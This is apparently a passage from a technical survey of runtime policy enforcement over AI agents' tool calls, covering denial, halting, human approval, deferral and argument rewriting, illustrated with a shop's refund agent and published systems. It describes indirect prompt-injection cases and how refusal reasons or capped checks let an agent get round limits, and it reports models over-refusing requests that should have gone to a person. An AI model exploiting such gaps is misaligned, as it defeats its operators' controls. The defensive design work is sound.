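Ligatti and colleagues show that if the program can attempt any sequence of actions, the more powerful automata can precisely enforce no more policies than the weaker ones. All of them precisely enforce exactly the safety properties. Suppose the beginning of a run violates the policy but a later action could still repair it. The enforcer must change that beginning in case the run ends there, but must also leave it unchanged in case the repair comes. Being able to drop or insert actions does not resolve this conflict.

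The same authors consider precise enforcement the usual standard for interactive programs, which need an action's return value before they can continue. An agent is such a program, so denying a call cannot enforce any policy that halting the run could not. Schneider had already said in a footnote that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one is "not materially different" from terminating the program.

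The choice matters to the customer, though. Transparency protects only runs that comply from beginning to end, so once the agent has proposed the second refund, the theory allows the email to be either sent or lost. Choosing between deny and halt means deciding how much of an offending run is worth keeping, and neither principle determines that.

Effective enforcement gives the more powerful automata more scope, because the output only has to be equivalent to the original run.

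| Automaton | Precise enforcement | Effective enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | safety properties | safety properties and a few others |
| Suppression | safety properties | more than truncation |
| Insertion | safety properties | more than truncation; suppression covers some policies that insertion does not, and the reverse |
| Edit | safety properties | renewal properties and a few special cases |

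Suppression can handle some cases that truncation cannot. Suppose a policy requires users to log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated one alone. A suppression automaton drops the unauthenticated login and waits. If an authenticated login follows, the omission makes no difference. A truncation automaton must either allow the unauthenticated login, which may leave a violation, or halt, which may cut off a run that would have complied.

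Renewal properties are a much larger class. An endless run complies with such a policy exactly when it returns to a compliant state infinitely often. If all runs are finite, every policy that judges each run on its own belongs to the class. An edit automaton could therefore enforce "an email follows every refund" by holding the refund back until the agent proposes the email, then releasing both. But the agent would be waiting for a confirmation number that doesn't exist until the refund is released.

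Halting can also cause damage. Ligatti and colleagues describe programs that acquire a resource, use it at most twice and then release it. The operator then tightens the limit to one use. A truncation automaton that halts the program at the second use leaves the resource locked. A suppression automaton drops the second use and lets the program release the resource. An insertion automaton can insert the release and then halt the program. This suggests that a halt rule for agents should include clean-up steps.

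In AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues define `stop` as replacing the planned action with the action that marks the agent's task as finished. In one of their tests, the instructions tell a robot to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. The rule fires at the last step, so the laptop stays dry, but the run ends with the robot still holding the full mug. In each of ten categories of hazardous task, the rules reduced the share that the robot completed to zero, from as much as 78.57% for tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so the rules may also have stopped some harmless runs.

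### Actions that the enforcer cannot control

The automata so far can block or add any action. Basin (2012) and his co-authors dropped that assumption and separated the actions that an enforcer can prevent from those that it can only observe. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, extended the distinction to four kinds of action:

- *controllable* actions, which the monitor can block or insert, such as opening a file;
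- *suppressible* actions, which it can block but not insert, such as sending an email;
- *insertable* actions, which it can add but not block, such as an extra delay;
- *observable* actions, which it can neither block nor add.

In a later paper that Khoury and Hallé quote, Ligatti and his co-authors call sending an email *un*suppressible. The word means different things in the two papers. An enforcement point can refuse to send an email, but it cannot pretend to have sent it, let the agent receive the customer's reply, and then decide that the email should not have gone out. Holding the refund back until the agent proposes the email would require a similar pretence.

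A monitor can abort a run only before an action that it can block, so it can't enforce some safety properties, as Schneider acknowledged. Suppose the shop promises a refund within 14 days of receiving a returned parcel. Once the fifteenth day begins without a refund, no continuation can repair the violation, so the promise is a safety property. But the violating event is the passage of time, which the enforcement point can't block, and halting the agent would only delay the refund further. The rule "no refund more than 14 days after delivery" is enforceable because the violating event is a refund, which the enforcement point can block.

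### When no rule fits

An enforcer also needs a default for actions that its rules do not cover, and formal models differ on this default. In the automata of Ligatti and colleagues, a missing transition halts the program. In *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* by Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), if the monitor has no instruction for an action, it lets the action pass and stops intervening for the rest of the run. Under that convention, if a shop forgot to write a rule for emails, it would lose its checks on refunds as soon as the agent sent an email.

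Aceto and his co-authors also give a procedure that turns any formula in the safety part of an expressive logic into a correct suppression monitor. This addresses Cassar's complaint that anyone writing an edit automaton has to specify how to enforce a policy as well as what it requires. People who write rules for agents likewise have to supply both the condition and the outcome. Given the rule "never refund an order twice", a generator could work out which call to drop, but not whether an agent that had attempted a second refund should be allowed to continue.

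### What the refused agent receives

The automata return nothing to the program when they drop an action. An agent needs a reply, because the model chooses its next step based on the last result. Suppose a shop rule requires `lookup_customer` before any refund, and the agent attempts a refund without it. The enforcement point could reply in four ways.

- *Silence*: an empty result. The agent cannot tell a refusal from a refund that returned no text, and may tell the customer that the shop has paid.
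- *An error*: "The call failed." The agent knows that no money moved, but may suspect an outage and try again.
- *A reason*: "This run has not looked up the customer."
- *Steps*: "Call `lookup_customer` for order 4417, then repeat the refund."

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy language for agents' tool calls, separates the decision to refuse a call from what happens next. A rule can only allow or forbid a call, and a `fallback` field specifies how to handle a forbidden call: terminate the run, ask the user for confirmation, or return a message. The default is the message, which gives the reason for the refusal, adds "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task", and repeats the user's original request.

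Progent's running example shows why the default matters. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to Slack. One email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, an attack called indirect prompt injection. When the agent tries to forward the inbox, Progent blocks the call and returns the message to the agent, which goes on to post the summary. If Progent had terminated the run instead, the inbox would have been just as safe, but the user would have had no summary. Halting on every suspicious call would also let anyone who can email the agent stop its work.

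AgentSpec's `llm_self_examine` is similar, and is in effect a deny with a reason. Wang and colleagues define it as giving the model an observation that its planned action violates a rule, after which the model plans a corrective action for the same request.

In some frameworks, a technical setting determines whether a deny refuses one call or halts the whole run. Axia Studio's *Policies*, a documentation page for the agent runtime aioc, describes two ways of delivering a refusal. With `tool_result`, the model receives a structured result with the status "denied" and can respond to it. With `throw`, the runtime raises an exception in the developer's program. If the program doesn't catch it, the run normally ends, even though the rule specified only deny. `throw` is the default, so a rule-writer who wants the agent to explain the refusal to the customer has to choose `tool_result` explicitly.

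In the Strands Agents framework's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a rule's effect can be `allow`, `deny` or `steer`. A steer rule has a `guidance` text that redirects the agent "instead of a hard block". The toolkit checks deny rules first, then steer, then allow, so a call that matches a steer rule never reaches the allow rules and presumably does not run as proposed. Deny rules can also show the model a reason, so steer looks like a deny with more helpful wording. Unlike a rewrite, steer leaves the agent to correct the call. The separate name may still be useful in a log, where an operator could treat steers as routine and denials as worth investigating.

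### Do informative refusals help?

Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a checking layer for voice assistants in cars whose refusals list the exact calls that are missing. They use "obligation" for a call that the agent still owes, whereas in XACML the enforcement point carries out the obligation itself. One rule in their example policy requires the assistant to close every window that is open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. The layer works as follows:

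1. It takes the latest readings, here 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% for the four windows.
2. It works out what the car's state would be after the calls in the agent's draft.
3. It fills in a closing call for every window that would still break the rule.
4. It removes the calls that the agent has already made or included in the draft.

If the draft only turns on the air conditioning, it goes back to the agent with two calls written out in full, one for the driver's window and one for the front passenger's.

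The layer was tested on 30 hidden tasks from CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, with three attempts at each. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8.

| | Organisers' baseline | With the checking layer |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in at least one attempt | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Solved in all three attempts | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Tokens per attempt | 82,000 | 362,000 |
| Time per turn | 3.2 seconds | 19.2 seconds |

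The gain is four tasks in the first row and one in the second. Bouchekir and colleagues attribute the difference to the model still writing a new draft each time, and to the fact that the checks produce no findings when no compiled rule covers the task. Their layer also includes 25 other checks and a second model that reviews doubtful findings, so the figures do not show how much the written-out calls contributed.

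*Think Before You Act* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the feedback. Its decision gate, JevAct, checks calls that change data and whether an agent is giving up on a customer too early. Code checks whatever can be verified from the tool records, and a small model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. When the gate rejects a proposed action, it tells the agent which checks failed or which troubleshooting steps remain.

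Eight models worked through 114 telecom support tasks with simulated customers, three times each. On average, the gate raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 16.9 percentage points over the same model in an ordinary agent loop. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. On 50 airline tasks, four models improved by this measure and two got worse. The telecom gain seems to depend on which model simulates the customers. With a different one, the change was −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

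The most useful test for refusal messages is a placebo that refused every data-changing call once, whether or not the call was correct. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, from a single run of each.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Objections per task |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% | none |
| Placebo | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Code checks only | 68.0% | 0.28 |
| Full gate | 72.0% | 0.38 |

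For GPT-4.1, a second look without a specific complaint did not help. A repeat with three runs per task gave a similar result. Rechecking every call raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 26.0% to 28.0%, while the full gate raised it to 40.0%. But for another model, gpt-oss-120b, rechecking every call raised the share from 32.0% to 42.0%, as much as the full gate did. Apparently some models need to know what is wrong, while others only need a chance to reconsider. The placebo and the gate differ in which calls they stop as well as in the message the agent receives, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording.

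Both systems eventually stop checking revisions. JevAct allows two revisions of a data-changing call and then lets the next proposal through unchecked. The in-car layer also limits its rounds of revision. If definite errors remain after the last round, it requests one more revision and releases the result unchecked. Neither system is sound in the sense of Ligatti, Bauer and Walker. Limiting the checks may be reasonable for a tool that helps an honest agent make fewer mistakes, but if such a tool guarded the shop's refunds, an agent that kept asking would get the refund.

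### Reasons and manipulated agents

Giving a reason for a refusal can also help an attacker. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to refund €150 on an accomplice's order, and the refusal explains that refunds above €100 need the shift manager's approval. The agent now knows that two refunds of €75 would avoid that approval. Progent's default message even includes a suggestion to try other arguments.

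The best available evidence on whether reasons help a refused agent find another route is indirect. Progent, which returns reasons by default, reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Reasons do not seem to have opened many new routes. But Shi and colleagues use policies that block every call no rule allows, and the policy for each task lists little beyond what the task needs, so a refused agent has few other routes to find. The shop's refund rules leave more routes open. The result therefore supports giving reasons more strongly where the rules permit only a narrow list of calls than where they mainly list what is forbidden.

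Withholding the reason for a refusal would not protect the shop for long either, because an agent that is refused a €150 refund can halve the amount on its next try. The rule limits each refund, but the shop wants to limit the total. A cap on total refunds per order or per customer would do that whether or not the agent knows about it.

The usual argument against refusing a call without saying why is that an honest agent will retry blindly. GPT-4.1's result with the placebo partly supports this, since being stopped without a specific complaint did not help it find the right call, but the result does not show that the agent would keep retrying. JevAct addresses that risk with feedback that, after a second objection, tells the agent to answer the user instead of calling the tool again.

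How much to disclose can therefore depend on what the rule is for. If a rule catches slips such as a skipped lookup, the shop loses nothing by listing the missing steps. If it guards against theft, the shop can send the agent a general refusal and log the exact reason. Axia Studio supports this with two fields, a machine-readable `reason` for logs and a `publicReason` for people outside the runtime. An agent that proposes to email one customer's record to another has probably been manipulated already, and a better explanation will not make its next call more trustworthy. The shop then has good grounds to halt the run, even though an attacker could trigger the same rule to interrupt its service.

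## Holding a call for a person's approval or for missing facts

Unlike deny and halt, which decide a call immediately, confirm holds the call until a person allows or denies it. Suppose the shop's agent proposes `issue_refund(5120, 900)` for a coffee machine and a grinder that a customer is returning. Because the amount is above €100, the refund is held until the shift manager answers.

In the simplest design, her approval releases the call directly. Faramesh instead records the approval and evaluates the call again. In Fatmi's notation, A is the action, P the policies and S the recorded state:

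Eval(A, P, S) = DEFER

S′ = S with the manager's approval of A added

Eval(A, P, S′) = PERMIT, DEFER or DENY

The rule therefore has to test for the approval, as in "hold refunds above €100 unless the state contains a manager's approval", or the second evaluation would hold the call again. The second evaluation also applies every other rule to the current facts. If a colleague has refunded order 5120 by bank transfer in the meantime, the rule against double refunds stops the call despite the approval. If the approval released the call directly, without a second evaluation, the shop would pay twice.

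### Why confirm is not a milder deny

At first, confirm and deny have the same effect, because the tool doesn't run. The agent runtime aioc originally had only allow and deny, and its maintainers later added `require_approval`, which blocks a call just as deny does. The design document, aioc's *RFC-0004* (2026), gives three reasons for keeping the two apart:

- A log that records both as deny cannot distinguish a refusal from a request for review.
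- The program around the runtime has no consistent signal for starting an approval process.
- The model cannot learn whether the call is pending or permanently blocked.

The outcome affects what the agent tells a customer who asks for a refund. If the agent receives "denied", it tells her there will be no refund, but if it receives "approval required", it can tell her that a manager will look at her request.

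Confirm also requires somebody with the authority to approve the action. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer for business decisions such as insurance payouts. It separates actions that need a more senior person's approval from actions that nobody may take. Escalating a prohibited action cannot make it permissible, so the right outcome is deny. If the shop used "confirm" as a gentler version of "deny" in its rule against double refunds, a hurried manager could approve a payment that the shop never wants to make.

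aioc treats a missing policy, an invalid policy result or an error in the policy code as deny, never as `require_approval`. Otherwise, anyone who could make a rule crash could have a prohibited call sent to a busy employee for approval.

A confirm outcome can also replace a denial. In AARM, some actions are forbidden by default but become acceptable when the context fits the user's request. Errico's example is an agent that tries to delete database records after its user asked it to clean up yesterday's test data. The system either allows the deletion or asks a person, depending on how confident it is.

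Language models that decide for themselves seem to confuse refusing a request with referring it to a person. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, gave a Korean model with 27 billion parameters a written policy and a customer's request, and had it choose one of seven actions. A hidden program computed the correct action for each of 300 constructed cases. Three versions of the model with different additional training, answering without reasoning first, recognised 95% to 99% of the 51 cases that called for refusal, but only 41% to 56% of the 39 that called for a human. Between 28% and 36% of their refusals were wrong, so they probably refused some requests that a person could have approved. Reasoning raised the original model's overall accuracy from 70.7% to 88.0%. The cases are artificial, but the results support having a rule specify whether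 to refuse or refer wherever the rule-writer knows this in advance.

### Missing authority and missing facts

Confirm holds a call for a person's approval, while defer holds it until a missing fact arrives. A €900 refund with complete paperwork needs only the manager's approval. Deferring it would leave it waiting until the deadline, because no further fact would settle it. A refund on a parcel that the warehouse hasn't scanned is missing a fact, and if the shop sent it to the manager, she could only phone the warehouse.

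AARM uses STEP_UP to hold a call for a person's approval and DEFER to hold it for missing facts. Errico requires DEFER when rules of equal priority conflict, when a rule tests context that has no value yet, or when the system's confidence score, if it uses one, falls below a set threshold. In one example, an agent starts replacing a system's credentials outside the usual maintenance window. The user's request is ambiguous, and nothing earlier in the session explains the timing, but more context might settle the matter without involving a person.

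Fatmi's single DEFER decision keeps the set of decisions small, and every held call later goes through the same evaluation again. But DEFER alone does not specify whether the enforcement point should notify a manager or wait for the warehouse. Fatmi leaves approval screens and escalation paths out of the design, so the surrounding program must determine whom to ask.

Tallam goes the other way and defines three ways to wait.

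| Primitive | What it waits for | What the rule supplies | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | a condition, such as a fresh check of the agent's authority | the condition and an optional timeout | the run resumes |
| Defer | a condition, such as a device's security check | the condition and a deadline | the system evaluates again, often choosing pause or escalate |
| Escalate | a higher authority: a person, an agent with more authority or an outside workflow | the context and the authority to ask | no time limit in the definition |

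Pause and defer differ mainly in the last column. Taken literally, the definition of pause lets a run continue after a timeout even if the pause's condition was never met. Tallam's architecture is meant to block actions when a check fails, so a later check would presumably catch this, but the definition doesn't require one. An escalation that nobody answers could wait forever.

The higher authority can reply to an escalation with any of Tallam's six primitives. For example, the manager could answer the €900 request by changing the amount to €600. If she could only approve or reject the call, she would have to reject it and wait for the agent to propose the lower amount.

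"Escalate" also implies something about who is asked. In a plain confirm, that person may be the customer, who can consent to the cancellation of her own order but has no authority over the shop's money. Han and colleagues make this distinction explicit, and also separate both from a request for clarification. Their hidden program checks the conditions in a fixed order and stops at the first that holds:

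1. *Refuse* if the request is prohibited and no human approval could permit it.
2. *Escalate* if only an authorised person could permit it, or if the policy requires human review.
3. *Ask for clarification* if a required value is missing and only the customer can supply it.
4. *Ask for confirmation* if the action has a side effect that needs the customer's consent and she has not yet given it.
5. Otherwise, *call the tools* that the request needs, or *answer* from the policy if no tool is necessary.

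Suppose a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order". The agent has to ask which one she means before asking whether she really wants to cancel it. Asking for confirmation first would be pointless, because her consent would not apply to any particular cancellation. Where to place escalation in the sequence is more debatable. If a manager receives the request before anyone has asked which order it concerns, the manager has to ask the customer. Han and colleagues chose their sequence so that every test case would have exactly one correct action, and a support desk might reasonably swap the second and third steps.

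A clarification does not have to hold a call, because the agent can propose a complete call once the customer's answer supplies the missing argument. Denying the incomplete call with the reason "order number missing" has much the same effect. The `require_evidence` outcome of Bhadane and colleagues is closer to defer. It names the facts that the policy requires and blocks the action until they are on record. Their `pause` outcome is for cases where the facts are known but it is not known which rules apply. For example, a company changes its policy and the transition rules assign a case to neither the old version nor the new one.

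### What the person sees, and who may answer

Errico requires the system to make the full context of an action available to the approver. An insurance case in Bhadane and colleagues shows why a summary is not enough. A program extracts three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines from a property insurance application. The agent condenses them to "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy. A junior underwriter approves it based on that summary, although the insured value is $8.2 million and the rules require a senior underwriter.

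Their remedy is to store facts and the agent's descriptions as separate kinds of record, so that a summary can never replace the facts it summarises. A request for review then lists the facts, any statements that contradict them, any approvals that do not match, and the rules that apply. On the shop's approval screen, the list of returned items should therefore come from the shop's own database. The agent's sentence "the customer is returning everything" can appear next to it, labelled as the agent's. However, an attacker who controls part of the approval dialog's text can make it show something other than what will run.

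The junior underwriter's approval also failed because he had access to the button but lacked the authority to use it for that case. Authority can depend on the amount, the product, the jurisdiction, any delegation and the separation of duties. A rule that only requires asking a person doesn't specify who has the authority to approve. The shop's rule could require a shift manager who did not handle the original sale, and a finance director for amounts above €5,000.

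AARM sends approval requests to configured approvers and records the approver's identity, answer and time in a signed receipt. The approver's answer should arrive by a route that the agent cannot write to. If a chat message reading "my manager says it's fine" counted as approval, a customer could approve her own refund.

### Which call the approval covers

An approval that specifies only "a refund on order 5120" would let the agent change the amount afterwards. Fatmi's system, Faramesh, prevents this by tying permission to the exact call. It reduces the call to a standard form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes. When the decision is PERMIT, it issues a signed token containing the hash, the policy version and a digest of the recorded state. The tool runs only if the token matches. In Fatmi's own tests, none of 10,000 attempts to reuse a token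 for a different action succeeded, nor did any of 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy.

By default, each permission works once, which protects the shop when an agent repeats a call after a network error. In another test, 500 copies of the same deferred action waited for one approval, and all received the same answer. The drawback is that a hash identifies only a call's contents, not the agent's reason for making it. If the same order included two €60 kettles that arrived broken on different days, the second refund could look like a repeat of the first. The shop would have to include a claim number in the call or write a policy that permits repetition.

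### When the order changes after the approval

Even checking that the arguments match exactly misses some changes. The manager approves `issue_refund(5120, 900)` at 10:40, which covers €600 for the coffee machine and €300 for the grinder. At 10:45 the customer tells another employee that she will keep the grinder, and he corrects the return. At 10:50 the payment system is ready. The call still matches the one the manager approved, but the shop now owes €600.

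Bhadane and colleagues handle this by separating an *approval*, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an *allowance*, which is the system's permission to carry out the action now. In their own example, an agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 and approves one for $4,800. Before the payment, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval remains on record as a decision that was valid at the time, but the allowance is void, and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. The mechanism has four steps:

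1. When the system decides, it stores every input it used. This *decision read set* includes the facts of the case, earlier approvals, the approver's authority, the thresholds, the deadlines and the version of the policy.
2. Every later event goes into a log that nobody can edit. If an event changes something in the read set, the allowance becomes stale. Other events leave it in force.
3. The system evaluates a stale decision again and holds the action in the meantime.
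4. Immediately before the tool runs, the program that calls it checks that the allowance is still current. No new event may enter the log between this check and the call.

If the system made its decision at position n in the log, using the read set R, then at a later position m:

the allowance is current ⇔ no event from n + 1 to m changed anything in R

This is stricter than checking that the values at n and m are equal. Suppose the customer changes her mind again at 10:55 and returns the grinder, so the shop owes €900 once more. Comparing the values would accept the old approval. Under the rule above, the approval stays stale because the log still contains the change, and the manager has to look again. A second look seems reasonable for €900, since the manager approved the refund without knowing that the return had changed twice. A shop with many small refunds might prefer to compare values.

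A simpler system could catch the 10:45 change by re-evaluating all the rules before paying, if one of them limits refunds to the price of the returned items. Bhadane and colleagues concede that such a check would also have caught their larger estimate. The read set matters more for facts that no rule tests. Suppose the manager approved because a technician noted that the machine arrived faulty, and the technician later corrects the note to say somebody dropped it. No refund rule mentions technicians' notes, but the correction still voids the allowance if the read set includes what the manager saw. In the insurance case, a later approval by a senior underwriter covers the three known exceptions, so an inspector's report of a fourth makes the approval stale. A sensible default would be to include every fact on the approval screen in the read set.

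Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 hand-written cases, using scripted proposals instead of a live agent. They compared it with a system that checks each proposal only once.

| | One check | Checks after relevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that later events invalidated, and that the system caught | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Actions that took effect although the final facts ruled them out | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
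| Proposals sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |

The first two rows mostly confirm that the design works as specified, because the comparison system could not have caught a later change. The third row is more informative because it shows that the design requires more human attention, with nearly three times as many referrals. One extra hold was unnecessary because an amount had changed but stayed within the same approval limit.

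How much the read set covers also matters. In five further cases, 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each approval. A version that treated any change to the case as relevant made 74 new evaluations and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while the version with a read set did neither. Faramesh's digest may have the same weakness if it covers all the recorded state, because other customers' orders change constantly in a busy shop. Bhadane and colleagues declared the dependencies by hand, and they acknowledge that a read set missing one would leave an invalid approval in force.

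### Once, for the session, or as a standing rule

A manager who approves ten similar refunds a day will want to approve them all at once. Faramesh's permissions work once unless a policy says otherwise, and Errico lists batch approval of similar actions as a research question. A language that offers more has at least three scopes to define:

- *Once*: this call, with these arguments.
- *For the session*: any call in this run that stays within stated limits, such as refunds of up to €200 to this customer.
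- *Standing*: any such call in any run, until somebody withdraws the grant.

An approver who gives a standing grant is in effect writing an allow rule, which changes who should be able to give one. A manager who can approve single refunds of up to €1,000 could commit the shop to far more by clicking "always allow". The language could limit the total under a grant, or let only the people who write the rules give standing grants.

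Broader grants also weaken the protection against changed facts. When the manager approves future refunds, the orders to be refunded do not exist yet, so there are no facts to put in a read set. The grant has to include the conditions the manager would have checked.

Session grants are also a problem because an agent can change during a run. Suppose the manager lets the agent email a courier firm for the rest of the session, and the agent then reads a customer's message containing planted instructions. The grant still applies. A grant should therefore satisfy the confirm rule but leave the deny rules in force, including the one against outside emails after a customer lookup. Faramesh's second evaluation would do this if the system recorded the grant as part of the state.

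An expiry date on an approval has an effect only if some component acts on it. A policy result in aioc can carry an `expiresAt` time, but the field is informational, and the runtime must not treat it as a condition of approval. If a shop set it to Friday, the approval would still work on Saturday unless the shop's own program checked the date. Bhadane and colleagues require each expiry to be logged as an event before any later action that depends on it. The final check then catches an expired approval just as it catches a changed order.

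### When nobody answers

If the customer asks for her €900 at three in the morning, there may be no manager available to approve it. Faramesh denies a call when its time runs out. Errico makes deny the mandatory default when a DEFER expires and forbids systems from allowing the action. For STEP_UP, Errico only recommends denial on timeout, but the action must stay blocked until an approval decision arrives.

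Denying the call after a timeout protects the shop's money, but the agent should be told that the request expired and nobody rejected it. The customer can try again in the morning after a timeout, whereas a manager's rejection is a judgement on the claim. For DEFER, AARM requires a second receipt that records how the wait ended, so the log keeps the two cases distinct.

Refusing can also make the shop break a promise, for example if it owes refunds within 14 days and a request expires on the last day. The rule could name a deputy who receives the request after an hour, much as Tallam's expired defer often becomes an escalation. The rule could also depend on whether the shop can undo the action. When some doubt remains about the evidence, Bhadane and colleagues let reversible actions run under observation but send irreversible ones to a person. The shop might issue store credit overnight and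 cancel it in the morning if the manager objects, but it would hold a bank transfer.

The agent also needs to know what it may do while it waits. Errico divides the agent's other calls by whether they depend on the result of the deferred call. An email that includes the refund's confirmation number has to wait too, while a lookup for another customer should go ahead. If the number of deferred actions in a session exceeds a set limit, the system must deny further ones so the agent cannot build up an endless queue.

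aioc blocks a call that needs approval instead of holding it. The runtime reports that the call needs approval, using the same two delivery settings as for a refusal. It never retries or resumes the call, so after the manager approves, the shop's program has to arrange for a new one. The model might then propose €950, so the program has to check the new amount against the €900 the manager approved.

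The table sets out what each design fixes and what it leaves to the developer.

| | Who may approve | What an approval covers | If nobody answers | After the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errico (AARM, STEP_UP) | configured approvers | the suspended action | configurable timeout, deny recommended | the action may proceed; no second evaluation required |
| Fatmi (Faramesh) | left to the developer | one exact action, once by default | deny | evaluates the action again |
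| Tallam (escalate) | the authority named in the escalation | the run at the point where it stopped | not defined | applies whichever primitive the authority chose |
| Bhadane and colleagues | someone with standing for this case | one action, while its read set is unchanged | the action stays on hold; no time limit defined | evaluates again, then checks just before the tool runs |
| aioc | left to the developer | left to the developer | the call stays blocked | left to the developer |

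## Rewriting the arguments of a call

When only one argument of a call is wrong, a rule can rewrite that argument, which is faster than holding the call. If the agent proposes to refund €70 for the €60 kettle, the shop already knows the right amount and doesn't need to ask a manager. The rule changes the amount to €60, and the refund runs at once.

A rewrite is a function r that maps the agent's proposed call a to the call r(a) that the enforcement point runs. Runtime enforcement theory has the same operation. Aceto and colleagues write α▸β for a monitor that receives the action α from a program and passes on β instead. An edit automaton can do this by inserting β and dropping α. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) uses such automata to correct the commands of industrial controllers that malware has taken over.

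### When a rewrite is correct

Let P(a) mean that call a complies with the policy in the current state. A rewrite should meet three conditions for every call a:

1. The executed call complies: P(r(a)).
2. A compliant call stays unchanged: P(a) ⇒ r(a) = a.
3. Rewriting twice gives the same call as rewriting once: r(r(a)) = r(a).

Conditions 1 and 2 are soundness and transparency for single calls. Together they imply condition 3, because r(a) complies and r does not change compliant calls. A rewrite that changes its own output must break condition 1 or 2, so developers can find some mistakes simply by running the rewrite twice on sample calls. Condition 3 also matters in operation, since the same rule can apply to a call again after a retry or, in Faramesh, after a manager's approval.

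The shop's cap on refunds is the simplest case:

r(issue_refund(o, x)) = issue_refund(o, min(x, paid(o)))

Here paid(o) is the price of order o. The smaller of x and the price never exceeds the price, it equals x whenever x was acceptable, and applying the limit again doesn't change the result. But this limit assumes that the policy treats each refund separately. If the shop has already refunded €20 for a scratched lid, a proposed refund of €70 is reduced to €60, and the customer receives €80 in total for a €60 kettle. The limit should be paid(o) − refunded(o). Once nothing remains to refund, the rule should deny the call, because a refund of €0 might still return a confirmation number.

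If `send_email` accepts several addresses, another rule might delete every address except the shop's and the customer's from an email with order details. The rule leaves an email to permitted addresses unchanged, and applying it again deletes nothing more. Condition 1 is harder to guarantee, because one of the shop's addresses may be a distribution list that forwards to outsiders. If the only recipient is an outsider, the rewrite would leave the email with no recipients, so the rule should deny this call too.

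The third rule replaces a card number in an email with a token, a reference that only the shop's payment system can turn back into the number. This works only if the card number is detected. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a system that removes or generalises unnecessary private data in tool arguments. It guarantees this only for the data it detects, and its classifier found between 43% and 70% of the private items, depending on the category. A 16-digit parcel number may also be detected as a card number, and replacing it breaks condition 2. If the tokens have 16 digits, a second pass replaces the token with another token, which breaks condition 3. A distinct token format such as `card-7f3a` avoids this repeated replacement.

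Some rewriters are language models. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes one called the Minimizer, which filters a tool's arguments before execution to stop private user data from leaking. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so its developers can't prove that it meets any of the three conditions. The rewritten arguments should go through the ordinary rules again before the call runs.

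A rewrite can meet all three conditions and still be useless. A rule that turned every excessive refund into a refund of one cent would produce compliant calls, leave acceptable refunds alone and never change its own output. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, add the condition that is missing. Their checking layer has policies in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. When it denies a call with arguments x, a separate search can look for replacement arguments x′ in a finite set of candidates C:

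∃x′ ∈ C: EditOK(x, x′) ∧ D(x′) = allow

D is the layer's decision procedure, and EditOK defines which edits preserve the user's intent. In one example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. The search can reduce this to 40 only if the task allows a smaller amount. Lean proves that the policy allows the new call, but whether spending 40 still serves the user depends on how well EditOK is defined.

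### Doing less, doing something else, and narrowing

Some rewrites only reduce what a call does, for example by lowering a payment, removing recipients or disclosing less. *ArguShield* (2026) applies this to each argument value separately. A value may leave the agent only if it comes from an appropriate source, the task needs it, and the receiving tool is a suitable recipient. KEEP releases the value, ASK holds it for confirmation, and HIDE removes it from the call. A single call can therefore combine the allow, confirm and rewrite outcomes.

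Removing an argument can increase a call's effect. If `lookup_customer` took a name and a postcode, a rule that deleted the postcode to protect the customer's privacy could make the call return the records of everybody with her name. The rule-writer has to compare what the original and rewritten calls do.

Other rewrites substitute a different action and need a stronger justification, because someone who wants one action has not necessarily agreed to another. Sankar and colleagues found compliant replacements for 88 denied calls. In 64, the replacement sent a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The policy allows both replacements, but a customer who expected to use up her certificate may object to a charge on her card. In the same system, a customer's confirmation covers only the exact arguments she saw,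 which is a sensible safeguard for any substitution.

Automatic substitution is older than tool-calling agents. Sankar and colleagues cite two works from 2017, *Shield Synthesis* by Könighofer and colleagues and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by Alshiekh and colleagues. A shield is a monitor that blocks actions that would violate a formal safety specification or replaces them with safe ones. Substitution works well when any safe action will do, as when a robot about to hit a wall can turn left or right. Refunds of €1 and €60 are both safe for the shop, but the customer is owed only one of those amounts. The monitors of Lanotte and colleagues can send commands on their own when a controller fails to send a correct one, because the property they enforce describes the acceptable sequences of commands. A shop's refund rules rarely specify acceptable actions that fully.

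Narrowing leaves the call as it is and reduces the agent's permissions. If K is the set of permissions and δ is the part that the rule takes away, the two outcomes compare as follows:

rewrite: (a, K) → (r(a), K)

narrow: (a, K) → (a, K ∖ δ)

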